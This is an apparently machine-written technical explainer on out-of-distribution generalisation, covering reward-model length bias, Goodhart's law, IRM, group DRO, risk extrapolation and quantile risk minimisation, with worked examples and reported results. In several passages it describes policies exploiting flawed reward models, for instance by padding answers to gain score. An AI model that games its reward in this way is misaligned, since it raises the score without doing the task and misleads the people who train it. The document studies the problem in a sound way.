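# Risk extrapolation and synthetic environment generation beyond the training environments

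## Why does a proxy fail outside its training environments?

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the target people care about, usually because nobody can measure the target often or cheaply enough. A standard example is a reward model, which learns from human or machine preferences to score another model's outputs. Developers then train that other model, called the policy, to obtain a high score. The preferences come from a limited range of situations, so the score can be wrong outside that range. Research on out-of-distribution generalisation, or domain generalisation, addresses this problem. Some methods extrapolate from the differences between recorded situations, and others generate new situations to train on.

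This section uses answer length as its running example. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person preferred. They then fit a function R that gives each answer a score, usually assuming that answer A beats answer B with probability exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). This procedure doesn't separate the reasons for a preference from features that merely accompany them. Longer answers often contain more information, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may also associate length with quality without noticing it. The fitted function then rewards length itself, and a policy trained on its scores produces longer answers whether or not they are better.

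In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from training came from longer outputs. On WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions, training against the reward model increased the average output length from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Improvement at equal length made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. On technical questions from Stack Exchange the share was 53%, though those outputs had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

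Those were small models from 2023, and developers have since worked against the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. A language model padded correct answers to school mathematics questions from an average of about 171 words to 477. All five reward models showed a length bias. An older one favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised padding so heavily that short wrong answers could score higher than long correct ones.

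### Environments, risks and two kinds of change

An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and targets Y. It could be photographs from one country, or one group of annotators' judgements on one kind of question. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there, Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ measures error. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss.

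A spurious feature predicts the target in training, but its relation to the target changes elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but this relation changes in other settings, such as a beach. The difference between the two percentages suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, and pooling the pictures hides that difference. An invariant predictor relies only on relations that stay the same in every environment under consideration.

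Many of these changes are interventions, meaning they alter the mechanism that produces one or more of the variables. Putting the cow on a beach is an intervention, and so is the padding in the test by Fein and colleagues, which changes an answer's length but not its correctness.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Environments differ in σ². A regression of Y on X₁ alone finds the coefficient 1 in every environment. A regression on both inputs puts 1/(σ²+1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ²+1) on X₂, so the weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. In each environment, this regression gives the best linear prediction, because X₂ is a much less noisy sign of Y. But if someone sets X₂ to a million by hand, its prediction is off by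 nearly a million, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected. Length resembles X₂ because a good answer needs some room and so tends to be longer, but lengthening an answer does not improve it.

A new environment can differ from the training environments in its inputs, so that P(X) changes (covariate shift), or in the relation between inputs and target, so that P(Y|X) changes (concept shift). Which of these describes a given failure depends partly on what counts as the input. If X is only a text's length, padding changes the relation between X and quality. If X is the full text, a careful reader would still judge each text the same way, and padding only adds texts that the training data lacked. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) notes that when P(Y|X) is fixed, any predictor that uses the whole input already counts as invariant. A search for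 invariance then has nothing to remove, and the remedy is to make the predictor more accurate on rare or unfamiliar inputs.

### What mixtures of the training environments cover

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST from handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

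In a mixture with weight w on the first training environment and 1−w on the second, both non-negative, the colour agrees with the label at a rate of 0.8w + 0.9(1−w), which always lies between 80% and 90%. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the training environments. In the test environment, the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Writing 10% as a weighted sum of 80% and 90%, with weights that add up to one, requires weights of 8 and −7. This is an affine combination, and its negative weight puts it outside the hull. Ordinary training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where a model that saw only grey images scored 73.0%.

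Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest risk among the training environments. The risk of a mixture of environments is the weighted average of their separate risks, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single environment. In practice, keeping the highest risk low guards against a change in the environments' proportions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests group DRO on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, while group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights reached 96.6% on average and 84.6% on its worst group. The penalty mattered because a network that fits every training example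 perfectly already has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve.

Group DRO fails on Colored MNIST. A predictor that uses colour is right 80% of the time in its worse training environment, and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time, so group DRO favours colour. The same limit applies when the proxy is length. Group DRO can give more weight to long, poor answers only if the preference data contain some.

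### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Invariant causal prediction uses the differences between environments as evidence about causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) tests, for each subset of the input variables, whether a regression of the target on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. The method keeps only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. The target's dependence on its direct causes does not change when something else in the system changes, so the true set of causes passes with high probability, and the method rarely selects a variable that is not a cause. If the environments are too similar, nearly every subset passes, the passing subsets may have no variable in common, and the method then identifies no causes. It also assumes that no environment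 intervenes on the target. In the model with X₁ and X₂, the noise in Y varies between environments, so even the correct subset fails the test. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and single pixels are poor candidates for causes.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, adapts the idea to neural networks. It looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The best use of grass differs between the 80% country and the 90% country, so a representation that includes grass violates this condition. The practical version multiplies the predictions by a dummy factor of 1 and adds a penalty for the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that factor. A non-zero gradient means that scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the risk in that environment, so the predictor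 is not optimal there. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test, where a predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the proof covers only a specialised linear family with sufficiently many environments, and that the original work left open whether the practical version finds invariant predictors more generally.

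### Why every method has to assume a set of shifts

Suppose that no answer in the preference data is longer than 500 tokens. Readers in two possible worlds have the same preferences among answers up to that length, but in one world they like longer answers and in the other they dislike them. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any training procedure yields the same reward model, which is wrong in at least one of them. More data on answers of up to 500 tokens would not help, because those data would also be the same in both worlds.

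For this reason, the usual formulation minimises the worst risk over a chosen set of possible environments, and Krueger and colleagues note that the choice of set encodes the assumptions. Group DRO assumes mixtures of what the data already contain. Invariant causal prediction assumes interventions on anything except the target. IRM allows arbitrary changes to the other variables, as long as the expected target given its causes stays the same and the noise remains within a finite range. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more abstract setting, where even a guarantee that tolerates some error needs a structural assumption linking the observed region to the test region. Computation is also an obstacle, since *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) cites a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that generalising beyond the convex hull is NP-hard when one models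 the task as an online game, so an efficient algorithm for all cases probably does not exist.

Wider sets also place greater demands on the training data. The theorem behind IRM requires a number of environments that grows with the dimension of the data. Taken literally, this requirement is hopeless for images or text. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the need for sufficient and diverse training domains impractical and the guarantees that depend on it weak. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

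### Goodhart's law

A proxy can fail because of how it is used, as well as because the environment happens to change. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, including the regressional and extremal forms. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for noise. In the extremal form, selection reaches states unlike those in which the relation between proxy and goal was observed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects these two forms to the classical distinction between interpolation and extrapolation.

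The causal form arises when someone acting on the proxy changes the system in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the metric without teaching students anything, and padding an answer likewise raises its score without improving it. This can happen even to someone who understands the system well. Someone with a good model of wind speeds may rely on it to build so many windmills that they slow the wind and make the model wrong.

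The adversarial form involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly apocryphal) story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In their analysis, the reward ties the agent's interest to the metric, and the agent finds and changes some factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the system. Training a policy against a reward model comes close to this. The score becomes the policy's objective, and the search finds whatever raises it, including answers of a length that no annotator judged. An adaptive optimiser is enough to cause this, even without hostile intent. Such an optimiser is a search or learning process that responds to the current proxy and looks for whatever scores highest under it.

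### Extrapolation, generation and shifts that someone seeks

One response is extrapolation, which treats the differences between the training environments as a sample of the changes that may come, and prepares for larger changes of the same kind. For example, if colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in two training environments, it might agree only 10% of the time in the next one. Risk extrapolation (REx), in its two forms V-REx and MM-REx, prepares for such changes by training for risks that are low and equal across the training environments. The other response is to generate new environments or adversarial examples and train on them. This can cover kinds of change that are absent from the original data, if the generator can produce them.

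A proxy may face a shift that arises independently of its flaws or one that an optimiser seeks out. A camera may be moved to another country for reasons unrelated to its classifier's weak points, whereas a policy in training moves towards the answers that its current reward model overrates. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for where this training ends. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(R/β), where R is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The new environment therefore depends on the proxy, and repairing the proxy creates another new environment. In the paper's experiment, adding a length penalty to the reward of a small language model shortened its answers as intended, but the policy also became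 overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

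## How does risk extrapolation work?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero et al., 2021) argues that risk extrapolation makes a predictor less sensitive to larger shifts by reducing the differences between its risks in the training environments. If a predictor's risk rises from 10% to 20% between two training environments, a larger change in the same direction could raise it much further. If the risk is the same in both environments, a larger change in that direction leaves it unchanged.

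MM-REx (minimax REx) states this idea as a worst-case problem, and V-REx (variance REx) replaces the worst case with a simpler penalty.

### The two objectives

Suppose there are m training environments, and Rₑ(f) is the risk of predictor f in environment e. MM-REx gives each environment a weight λₑ. The weights must sum to one, and none may fall below a chosen minimum, λ_min. Training then minimises the highest weighted sum of risks that these rules allow:

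max Σₑ λₑRₑ(f), where Σₑ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λ_min.

This maximum has a closed form. Every environment receives at least λ_min, which uses up mλ_min of the total weight. The remaining 1 − mλ_min raises the sum most if all of it goes to the environment with the highest risk. The objective is therefore

(1 − mλ_min) · maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λ_min · Σₑ Rₑ(f).

With λ_min = 0, only the highest training risk remains, and MM-REx becomes group DRO. With a negative λ_min, the worst environment gets a weight above one and the others get negative weights, so the combination lies outside the convex hull. The objective then equals the highest risk plus |λ_min| times the sum of the gaps between the highest risk and each of the others. As λ_min goes to minus infinity, any gap makes the objective grow without bound, so the risks have to be exactly equal.

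V-REx adds up the training risks and penalises their variance:

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)).

With β = 0, V-REx is ordinary training, as long as the environments contribute equal amounts of data. As β goes to infinity, the risks again have to be equal. The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of risks. With two environments, then, the main difference is that the V-REx penalty grows with the square of the gap between the risks, while the MM-REx penalty grows in proportion to the gap.

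Equal risks alone do not make a predictor good, because one that guesses at random also does equally well in every environment. The other part of each objective, the highest risk or the sum of risks, favours the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal.

### Why a combination of risks is the risk in another environment

A risk is an average of losses in which each kind of example counts in proportion to its probability. If the possible examples are finite in number, Rₑ(f) = Σ Pₑ(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), where the sum runs over all pairs of input x and target y. The losses depend on the predictor, and only the probabilities depend on the environment. A weighted sum of risks can therefore be rearranged as

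Σₑ λₑRₑ(f) = Σ [Σₑ λₑPₑ(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y).

The bracketed term is a new set of probabilities, and the whole expression is the risk in an environment with those probabilities. MM-REx can therefore compute risks for unsampled environments without generating any data.

An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* works through a case with three possible inputs (0, 1 and 2) and two possible targets (0 and 1). Compared with the first environment, the second moves some probability k from the (input, target) pair (2, 0) to the pair (2, 1), which changes the relation between input and target for input 2. The risks in the two environments differ by k times the difference between the losses on those two pairs. They are equal only if the predictor gives both targets the same probability for input 2, which means treating that input as uninformative. A predictor trained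 in the ordinary way would instead predict each target's frequency for input 2 in the pooled data.

The third environment doubles the share of input 0 at the expense of input 1 but keeps the relation between input and target the same. Its risk matches that of the first environment only if the average loss on input 0 equals the average loss on input 1. Equalising risks thus discourages the use of relations that changed between environments and also evens out performance over inputs whose frequency changed.

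### Negative probabilities

The probabilities in the extrapolated environment always sum to one, but some may be negative. Suppose an input makes up 10% of one environment and 30% of another. With weights of 2 and −1, its share in the extrapolated environment is 2 × 10% − 30% = −10%. A distribution with negative probabilities is called a quasiprobability distribution, and no data set can have one.

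How soon this happens depends on the direction of the change. Another example in the appendix has two yes-or-no features. The first is present in 40% or 60% of cases and the second in 10% or 90%, and four training environments cover the four combinations. With λ_min = −1/2, one corner of the extrapolated set has the first feature in 80% of cases and the second in an impossible 170%. The same minimum weight therefore extends a small observed difference modestly but pushes a large one beyond what any environment could contain.

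*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* leaves open how negative probabilities affect training and the resulting predictors. A negative weight makes a convex loss function concave, so the extrapolated risk may not be convex, and convergence results for group DRO that rely on convexity may not apply. A higher loss on an example with negative probability also lowers the extrapolated risk.

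### Colored MNIST with two rules

Colored MNIST shows how the objective determines which feature a predictor uses. Suppose a predictor can use either colour or shape, and its risk is its error rate (zero-one loss). A predictor that uses colour is wrong on 10% of cases in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. One that uses shape is wrong on 25% of cases in all three.

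| Objective | Score for colour | Score for shape | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (sum of risks) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Colour |
| Group DRO (highest risk) | 0.20 | 0.25 | Colour |
| V-REx with β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Shape |
| MM-REx with λ_min = −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Shape |

The variance of 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.0025 if one divides by the number of environments. V-REx then gives colour a score of 0.3 + 0.0025β and shape a score of 0.5, so shape has the better score once β exceeds 80. Some later papers average the risks instead of adding them, which would halve this threshold to 40, so β values from different papers may not be comparable.

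MM-REx gives colour a score of 0.2 + 0.1 × |λ_min| and shape a score of 0.25, so it selects shape when λ_min is below −0.5. At exactly −0.5, the weights 1.5 and −0.5 describe an environment in which colour is wrong in 25% of cases, as often as shape is. Lowering λ_min further adds environments in which colour is wrong more often than shape.

The test environment, with its weights of −7 and 8, lies on the straight line through the two training environments because it differs from them only in how often colour agrees with the label. MM-REx doesn't need to extrapolate that far to solve the problem. A classifier that uses shape errs on 25% of cases everywhere on the line, so once training has settled on shape, it doesn't matter how far along the line the next environment lies. This reasoning doesn't cover shifts off the line. A minimum weight (λ_min) of −7 would also extend the set in the opposite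 direction, to an impossible environment where colour errs on −60% of cases. The set includes impossible environments whenever λ_min is below −1.

These thresholds assume that the predictor uses only one rule. Suppose instead that it follows colour on a random share q of cases and shape on the rest. The gap between its two risks is then 0.1q, and its V-REx score is 0.5 − 0.2q + 0.0025βq². For β above 40, the score is lowest when q = 40/β. The predictor still uses colour half the time at β = 80 and 4% of the time at β = 1,000, because the V-REx penalty depends on the square of the gap, which is tiny when the gap is small. The MM-REx penalty is proportional to the gap itself, so the best share drops from 100% to zero as λ_min falls below −0.5.

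### Training a network

Neural networks train on a smooth loss instead of the error rate, so the exact thresholds above do not apply to them, but the same pattern appears. In the Colored MNIST experiments, raising β made the network's risk more similar across environments where colour matched the label at different rates. Setting β to 100 gave the lowest worst-case training risk, which is the solution that group DRO would select. Stronger penalties raised the training risks, and the network stopped using colour.

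*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports these accuracies:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |

The test figures for V-REx, IRM and MM-REx have reported margins of error of 0.9 to 2.5 points, so the table does not establish a ranking among these three. The gap between them and the other two methods is far larger. According to the table's caption, some of its results came from tuning on the test set. V-REx and MM-REx also reused the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM, with only the penalty changed. The experiment therefore shows that equalising risks can remove a spurious feature under suitable settings, but not that a developer without test data would find those settings.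 On the DomainBed benchmark, where such tuning is not allowed, V-REx and ordinary training performed about equally well.

One of the most important settings is when to strengthen the penalty. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned any useful features, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to give the same answer to every image. If it is strengthened too late, the network has already memorised the training examples, so the risks and their variance are close to zero whatever features it uses. In the Colored MNIST runs, the best time was after about 100 passes through the data, around when memorisation began. The paper suggests using held-out data from the training environments to detect that point, but the idea came from these same runs and needs testing on another task.

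*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the starting point affects V-REx. On its version of Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 55.2% test accuracy from a random start and 71.6% after a period of ordinary training. Ordinary training alone reached 27.9%, and a network given only grey images reached 72.1%.

V-REx was also more stable than MM-REx, and the difference in their gradients may be why. At each training step, V-REx in effect gives environment e a weight of 1 + (2β/m) × (Rₑ − R̄), where R̄ is the average risk. For the colour rule at β = 80, these weights are 5 for the environment with the higher risk and −3 for the other. As the gap between the risks closes, both weights return smoothly to 1. MM-REx keeps the same weights however small the gap is, and swaps them abruptly when a different environment has the highest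 risk.

### Changes in the inputs

Risks can differ between environments even when only the frequency of the inputs changes. The appendix illustrates this with a predictor that must call each item costly or cheap without any information about it. The loss is 2 for calling a cheap item costly and 4 for calling a costly item cheap. Suppose 10% of the items are costly in one training environment and 20% in the other. Ordinary training and group DRO both produce a predictor that always answers "cheap", with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. Its risk would be 4 in a new environment where every item is costly.

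The two training risks are equal only if the predictor answers "cheap" a third of the time. Its risk is then 4/3 for any proportion of costly items, and no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk over all proportions. Equalizing the risks is a disadvantage if the proportions never change much, because it raises the risk in both training environments.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests the idea on images by adding covariate shift to Colored MNIST in three ways. The first version changes how many digits belong to each class. The second changes how common certain digits are within the classes. The third uses two shades each of red and green and changes how common each shade is. In all three, colour still predicts the label at different rates in the two training environments. A number p sets the size of the added shift, and at p = 0 the training environments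 do not overlap.

With the standard settings, V-REx outperformed IRM in all three versions. To check whether those settings were just bad for IRM, the experimenters tried 340 random combinations of settings at each value of p. When the added shift was large, IRM never did better than chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials with unequal classes, 23.7% with unequal digits (both at p = 0.1) and 2.0% with unequal shades (at p = 0.2). These rates support the claim that V-REx can handle the combined shifts, but most combinations of settings still failed. When the added shift was small, V-REx succeeded less often than IRM because it more often produced degenerate rules such as "the opposite of what the colour suggests".

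### Equality by making the better environment worse

The gap between two risks can shrink because the higher risk falls or because the lower one rises. In V-REx with two environments, the weight on the lower risk turns negative once the gap exceeds 2/β, and that part of the training step then pushes the lower risk up. This is desirable on Colored MNIST, where the low risk came from relying on colour, but in other problems the low risk may reflect real competence.

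Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse such a case in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They want a language model to treat a harmful request the same way however someone words it, so the different forms of a request serve as the environments. A program can check the model's answer to a multiple-choice version, but the answer to an open-ended version with manipulative wording has to be scored less reliably, often by another model. The language model usually does better on the multiple-choice version, and a variance penalty can close the gap by making its performance there worse.

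Wang and colleagues treat the multiple-choice risk as a fixed reference. The penalty is the squared distance between each open-ended risk and this reference, and its gradient flows only through the open-ended risk. If the open-ended score is below the reference, the penalty strengthens training on those answers. If the score is above it, the penalty pushes the score down, on the theory that the model may have exploited flaws in the scoring. Across tests on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, they report gains of 12.71% in group accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones. The method depends on a trustworthy reference for every request, and it would also push down an open-ended score that was higher for good reasons.

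V-REx limits the worst training risk if both of its terms are small. *ProME* (2026), which applies the penalty to environments inferred from the data, proves that the worst risk among K environments is at most their average risk plus √((K − 1) × variance). For the colour rule, this gives 0.15 + √0.0025 = 0.20, which is exactly its worst training risk. The bound applies only to those K environments, so predicting risk in new ones requires a further assumption about how far they may lie from the old ones, and neither β nor λ_min has an obvious correct value.

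### Extrapolating the distribution of risks

Eastwood and colleagues make that assumption probabilistic. They suppose that training and test environments are random draws from the same wider population, as hospitals might be draws from all hospitals in a country. Each predictor then has a distribution of risks over that population. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the predictor whose risk stays below the lowest possible level t with probability α:

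minimise t, such that P(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

With α = 0.5 the method minimises the median risk, and with α = 1 it minimises the worst risk that has any chance of occurring. Values in between avoid sacrificing performance to protect against environments that are possible but very unlikely. In principle α is easier to interpret than β, because a developer can decide that a predictor should do well in, say, 95% of hospitals.

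In practice, nobody knows the population, so the method estimates the distribution of risks from the m training risks. It places a small bell curve on each training risk and adds the curves together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The smoothed distribution has a tail that extends past the largest training risk, whereas simply counting the risks would give no probability to any value above it. As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile moves further out along this tail, and the method penalises any spread in the risks more heavily. With suitable rules for the width of the curves, the solution converges to the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal across environments.

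Fitting a single normal distribution to the risks shows the connection with V-REx, because the quantile is then the mean risk plus z standard deviations, where z grows with α. For the colour rule, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05 (the same variance as before), while shape has a constant risk of 0.25. The method therefore selects shape once z exceeds 2, which corresponds to an α of about 97.7%. The test environment, where colour errs on 90% of cases, lies 15 standard deviations above the mean, and two environments with error rates of 10% and 20% give no reason to think such an environment is probable. Quantile risk minimisation can still solve Colored MNIST, because an α close enough to 1 heavily penalises any difference in risk between environments, but α then no longer describes the real chance of doing well.

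Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. With only a few environments, a higher α still means more caution, but its meaning is less precise. The width of the bell curves also encodes a guess about how heavy the tail is, so the smoothing rule now contains the assumption about distance.

In a simulation of 1,000 environments from a known population, each choice of α gave the lowest risk at the matching quantile. The data came from a linear model with one cause and one effect of the target, and the noise in the effect varied between environments. As α approached 1, the weight on the effect approached zero and the weight on the cause approached its true value.

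The iWildCam data set is closer to real use. It contains photographs of 182 animal species from camera traps, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the risk on the test cameras at different points of the distribution.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
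| Quantile risk, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Here the extra caution did not worsen average performance, though Eastwood and colleagues note that 48 cameras may not be a representative sample. On a second data set, of molecules, ordinary training had a slightly lower mean risk (0.051 against 0.053 for α = 0.99), but the quantile method cut the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16. On Colored MNIST, after a period of ordinary training, the quantile method reached 71.4% accuracy, practically the same as V-REx.

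### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) keeps the affine combinations of MM-REx but applies them to IRM's penalty instead of the risk. This penalty is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to a dummy scaling factor. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that, if the gradient changes at a limited rate, the penalty is at most a constant times the total training risk. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on spurious features. In their Colored MNIST runs, the IRM penalty fell close to zero near the end of training, while test accuracy stayed below that of the extrapolated versions.

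Extrapolating this penalty requires changing it, because it is not linear in the distribution. Suppose the average gradient is +1 in one environment and −1 in another. The penalty squares this average, so it is 1 in each environment, but it is 0 in an equal mixture of the two because the gradients cancel. A weighted sum of the two penalties therefore does not equal the penalty in the combined environment. Yoshida and Slavakis solve this by squaring the gradient for each example before taking the average. The new penalty is linear in the distribution and never smaller than the original. They then substitute it for the risk in the MM-REx and V-REx formulas and add the result to the ordinary training loss.

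Equalising the replacement penalty across environments can pull the predictor away from the correct causal rule. The original penalty is zero when the predictions are optimally scaled, because positive and negative gradients cancel out, but the replacement stays above zero whenever the targets are noisy, because squares do not cancel. In the linear model that Yoshida and Slavakis use for testing, a number e sets the scale of the inputs in each environment. Even for the correct rule, the replacement penalty grows with e², so it is a hundred times larger at e = 2 than at e = 0.2.

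In their experiments, the benefits outweighed this drawback. They trained on increasingly similar pairs of environments and measured the average squared error in the weights on the causal inputs, whose true values were all 1. With e at 0.2 and 1, the error fell from 0.798 under IRM to 0.222 with the minimax version of the extrapolated penalty. With e at 0.2 and 0.6, it fell only from 1.418 to 1.006. Setting all the causal weights to zero would give an error of 1, so even with extrapolation, the method did no better than that when the two environments were this similar.

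On image data with a large network, the variance version did better than the minimax version. It raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, and the average over four data sets from 68.2% to 69.3%. The minimax version averaged 68.0%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the difference to the same instability that affects MM-REx, in which the worst environment changes often during training and each change shifts the gradient abruptly. The minimax version did better than the variance version with the linear model, which had only ten weights to learn, and on Colored MNIST when they replaced the large network with a small one.

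## When does risk extrapolation beat ordinary training?

The theoretical support for risk extrapolation is strongest when the training environments differ through interventions on the inputs and the target is equally hard to predict in all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves two theorems for this case, both about predictors whose risks are exactly equal across the training environments. V-REx and MM-REx guarantee this equality only as the penalty strength goes to infinity.

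The theorems require three assumptions. First, the inputs include every direct cause of the target. Second, the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the mechanism that produces the target stays the same. Third, the noise is equal across inputs, meaning the best possible prediction has the same expected loss for every input.

### Three interventions per input

Theorem 1 covers linear models with squared error. Suppose the target is Y = γ₁X₁ + … + γₙXₙ + ε, where γᵢ is zero for any input that is not a direct cause, and the predictor uses coefficients bᵢ. The prediction error is then the sum of (γᵢ − bᵢ)Xᵢ over all inputs, plus ε, so inputs with bᵢ = γᵢ drop out.

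Now suppose that some coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs that have wrong coefficients, there is always one, Xⱼ, that does not influence any of the others, because causes don't run in circles. If an experimenter sets Xⱼ to the value x, the rest of the error (call it S) does not react, and the risk is

(γⱼ − bⱼ)²x² + 2(γⱼ − bⱼ)x·E[S] + E[S²].

This is a quadratic function of x, so it takes any given value at most twice. Three different settings of Xⱼ therefore cannot all produce the same risk unless bⱼ equals the causal coefficient. With three interventions on every input, only the causal coefficients make all the risks equal.

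The earlier model, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows why two interventions are too few. If every noise term has variance 1, ordinary regression puts a weight of 0.5 on each input. Setting X₂ to x gives this predictor a risk of 1.25 + 0.25x². The risk is 2.25 at both x = 2 and x = −2, so these two interventions would not expose the mistake of relying on X₂. A third intervention at x = 3 would expose it, because the risk there is 3.5.

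Invariant causal prediction compares the whole distribution of errors between environments, whereas this proof needs only one number from each.

Theorem 2 drops the restriction to linear models, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs and a loss that is lowest only when the predictor outputs the true probabilities. The causal mechanism predicts equally well under all these interventions. Any other predictor gives different probabilities for some input x, so it does worse than the mechanism in the environment where an intervention sets the inputs to x. Krueger and colleagues present the theorem only as an aid to understanding, since it needs infinitely many environments. They add that ordinary training would not generally find the mechanism even with all those environments. For example, if nearly all the data came from the two training environments of Colored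 MNIST, ordinary training would still produce a model that relies on colour.

Theorem 1 is more practical, but its requirements are hard to meet for a reward model. A linear score on 4,000 features would need 12,000 environments, each with its own preference data and one feature held at a fixed value. Developers can do this for length by collecting answers of exactly 100, 200 and 300 words, but most features inside a neural network have no names and can't be set one at a time. The other assumptions are also doubtful. A person may prefer an answer because it is true, and the text alone may not show whether it is. If two groups of annotators have different tastes, the mechanism that produces the target differs between them.

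### Hard environments and badly fitted ones

A predictor can have a high risk in one environment because it fits that environment badly or because the targets there are noisy. REx treats the two cases alike. Suppose two groups of annotators rate the same kind of answer out of 100. The careful group gives 50 on average with a variance of 1, and the careless group gives 54 with a variance of 25. The predictor has to output a single score for both groups.

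| Objective | Score | Risk, careful group | Risk, careless group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, equal amounts of data | 52 | 5 | 29 |
| Group DRO | 54 | 17 | 25 |
| Exactly equal risks | 55 | 26 | 26 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 52 | 4 + 1 | 4 + 25 |

Group DRO moves the score all the way to the careless group's average, because that group has the higher risk even there. Equalising the risks is worse still, because it chooses a score of 55, which is outside the range of the two averages. This raises the careful group's risk until it matches the noise in the other group's ratings.

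Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, describe the problem for group DRO's objective, in which the environment with the noisiest targets can determine the answer. They study regret instead, the risk minus the lowest risk that any available predictor could reach in that environment. In the example, this subtracts 1 from the first group's risk and 25 from the second's, which removes the effect of the noise and gives an answer of 52. They also show that if the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, minimising the worst regret protects against new environments whose true regression function is a mixture of those seen in training. For squared error, the same guarantee needs a further assumption, such as constant noise.

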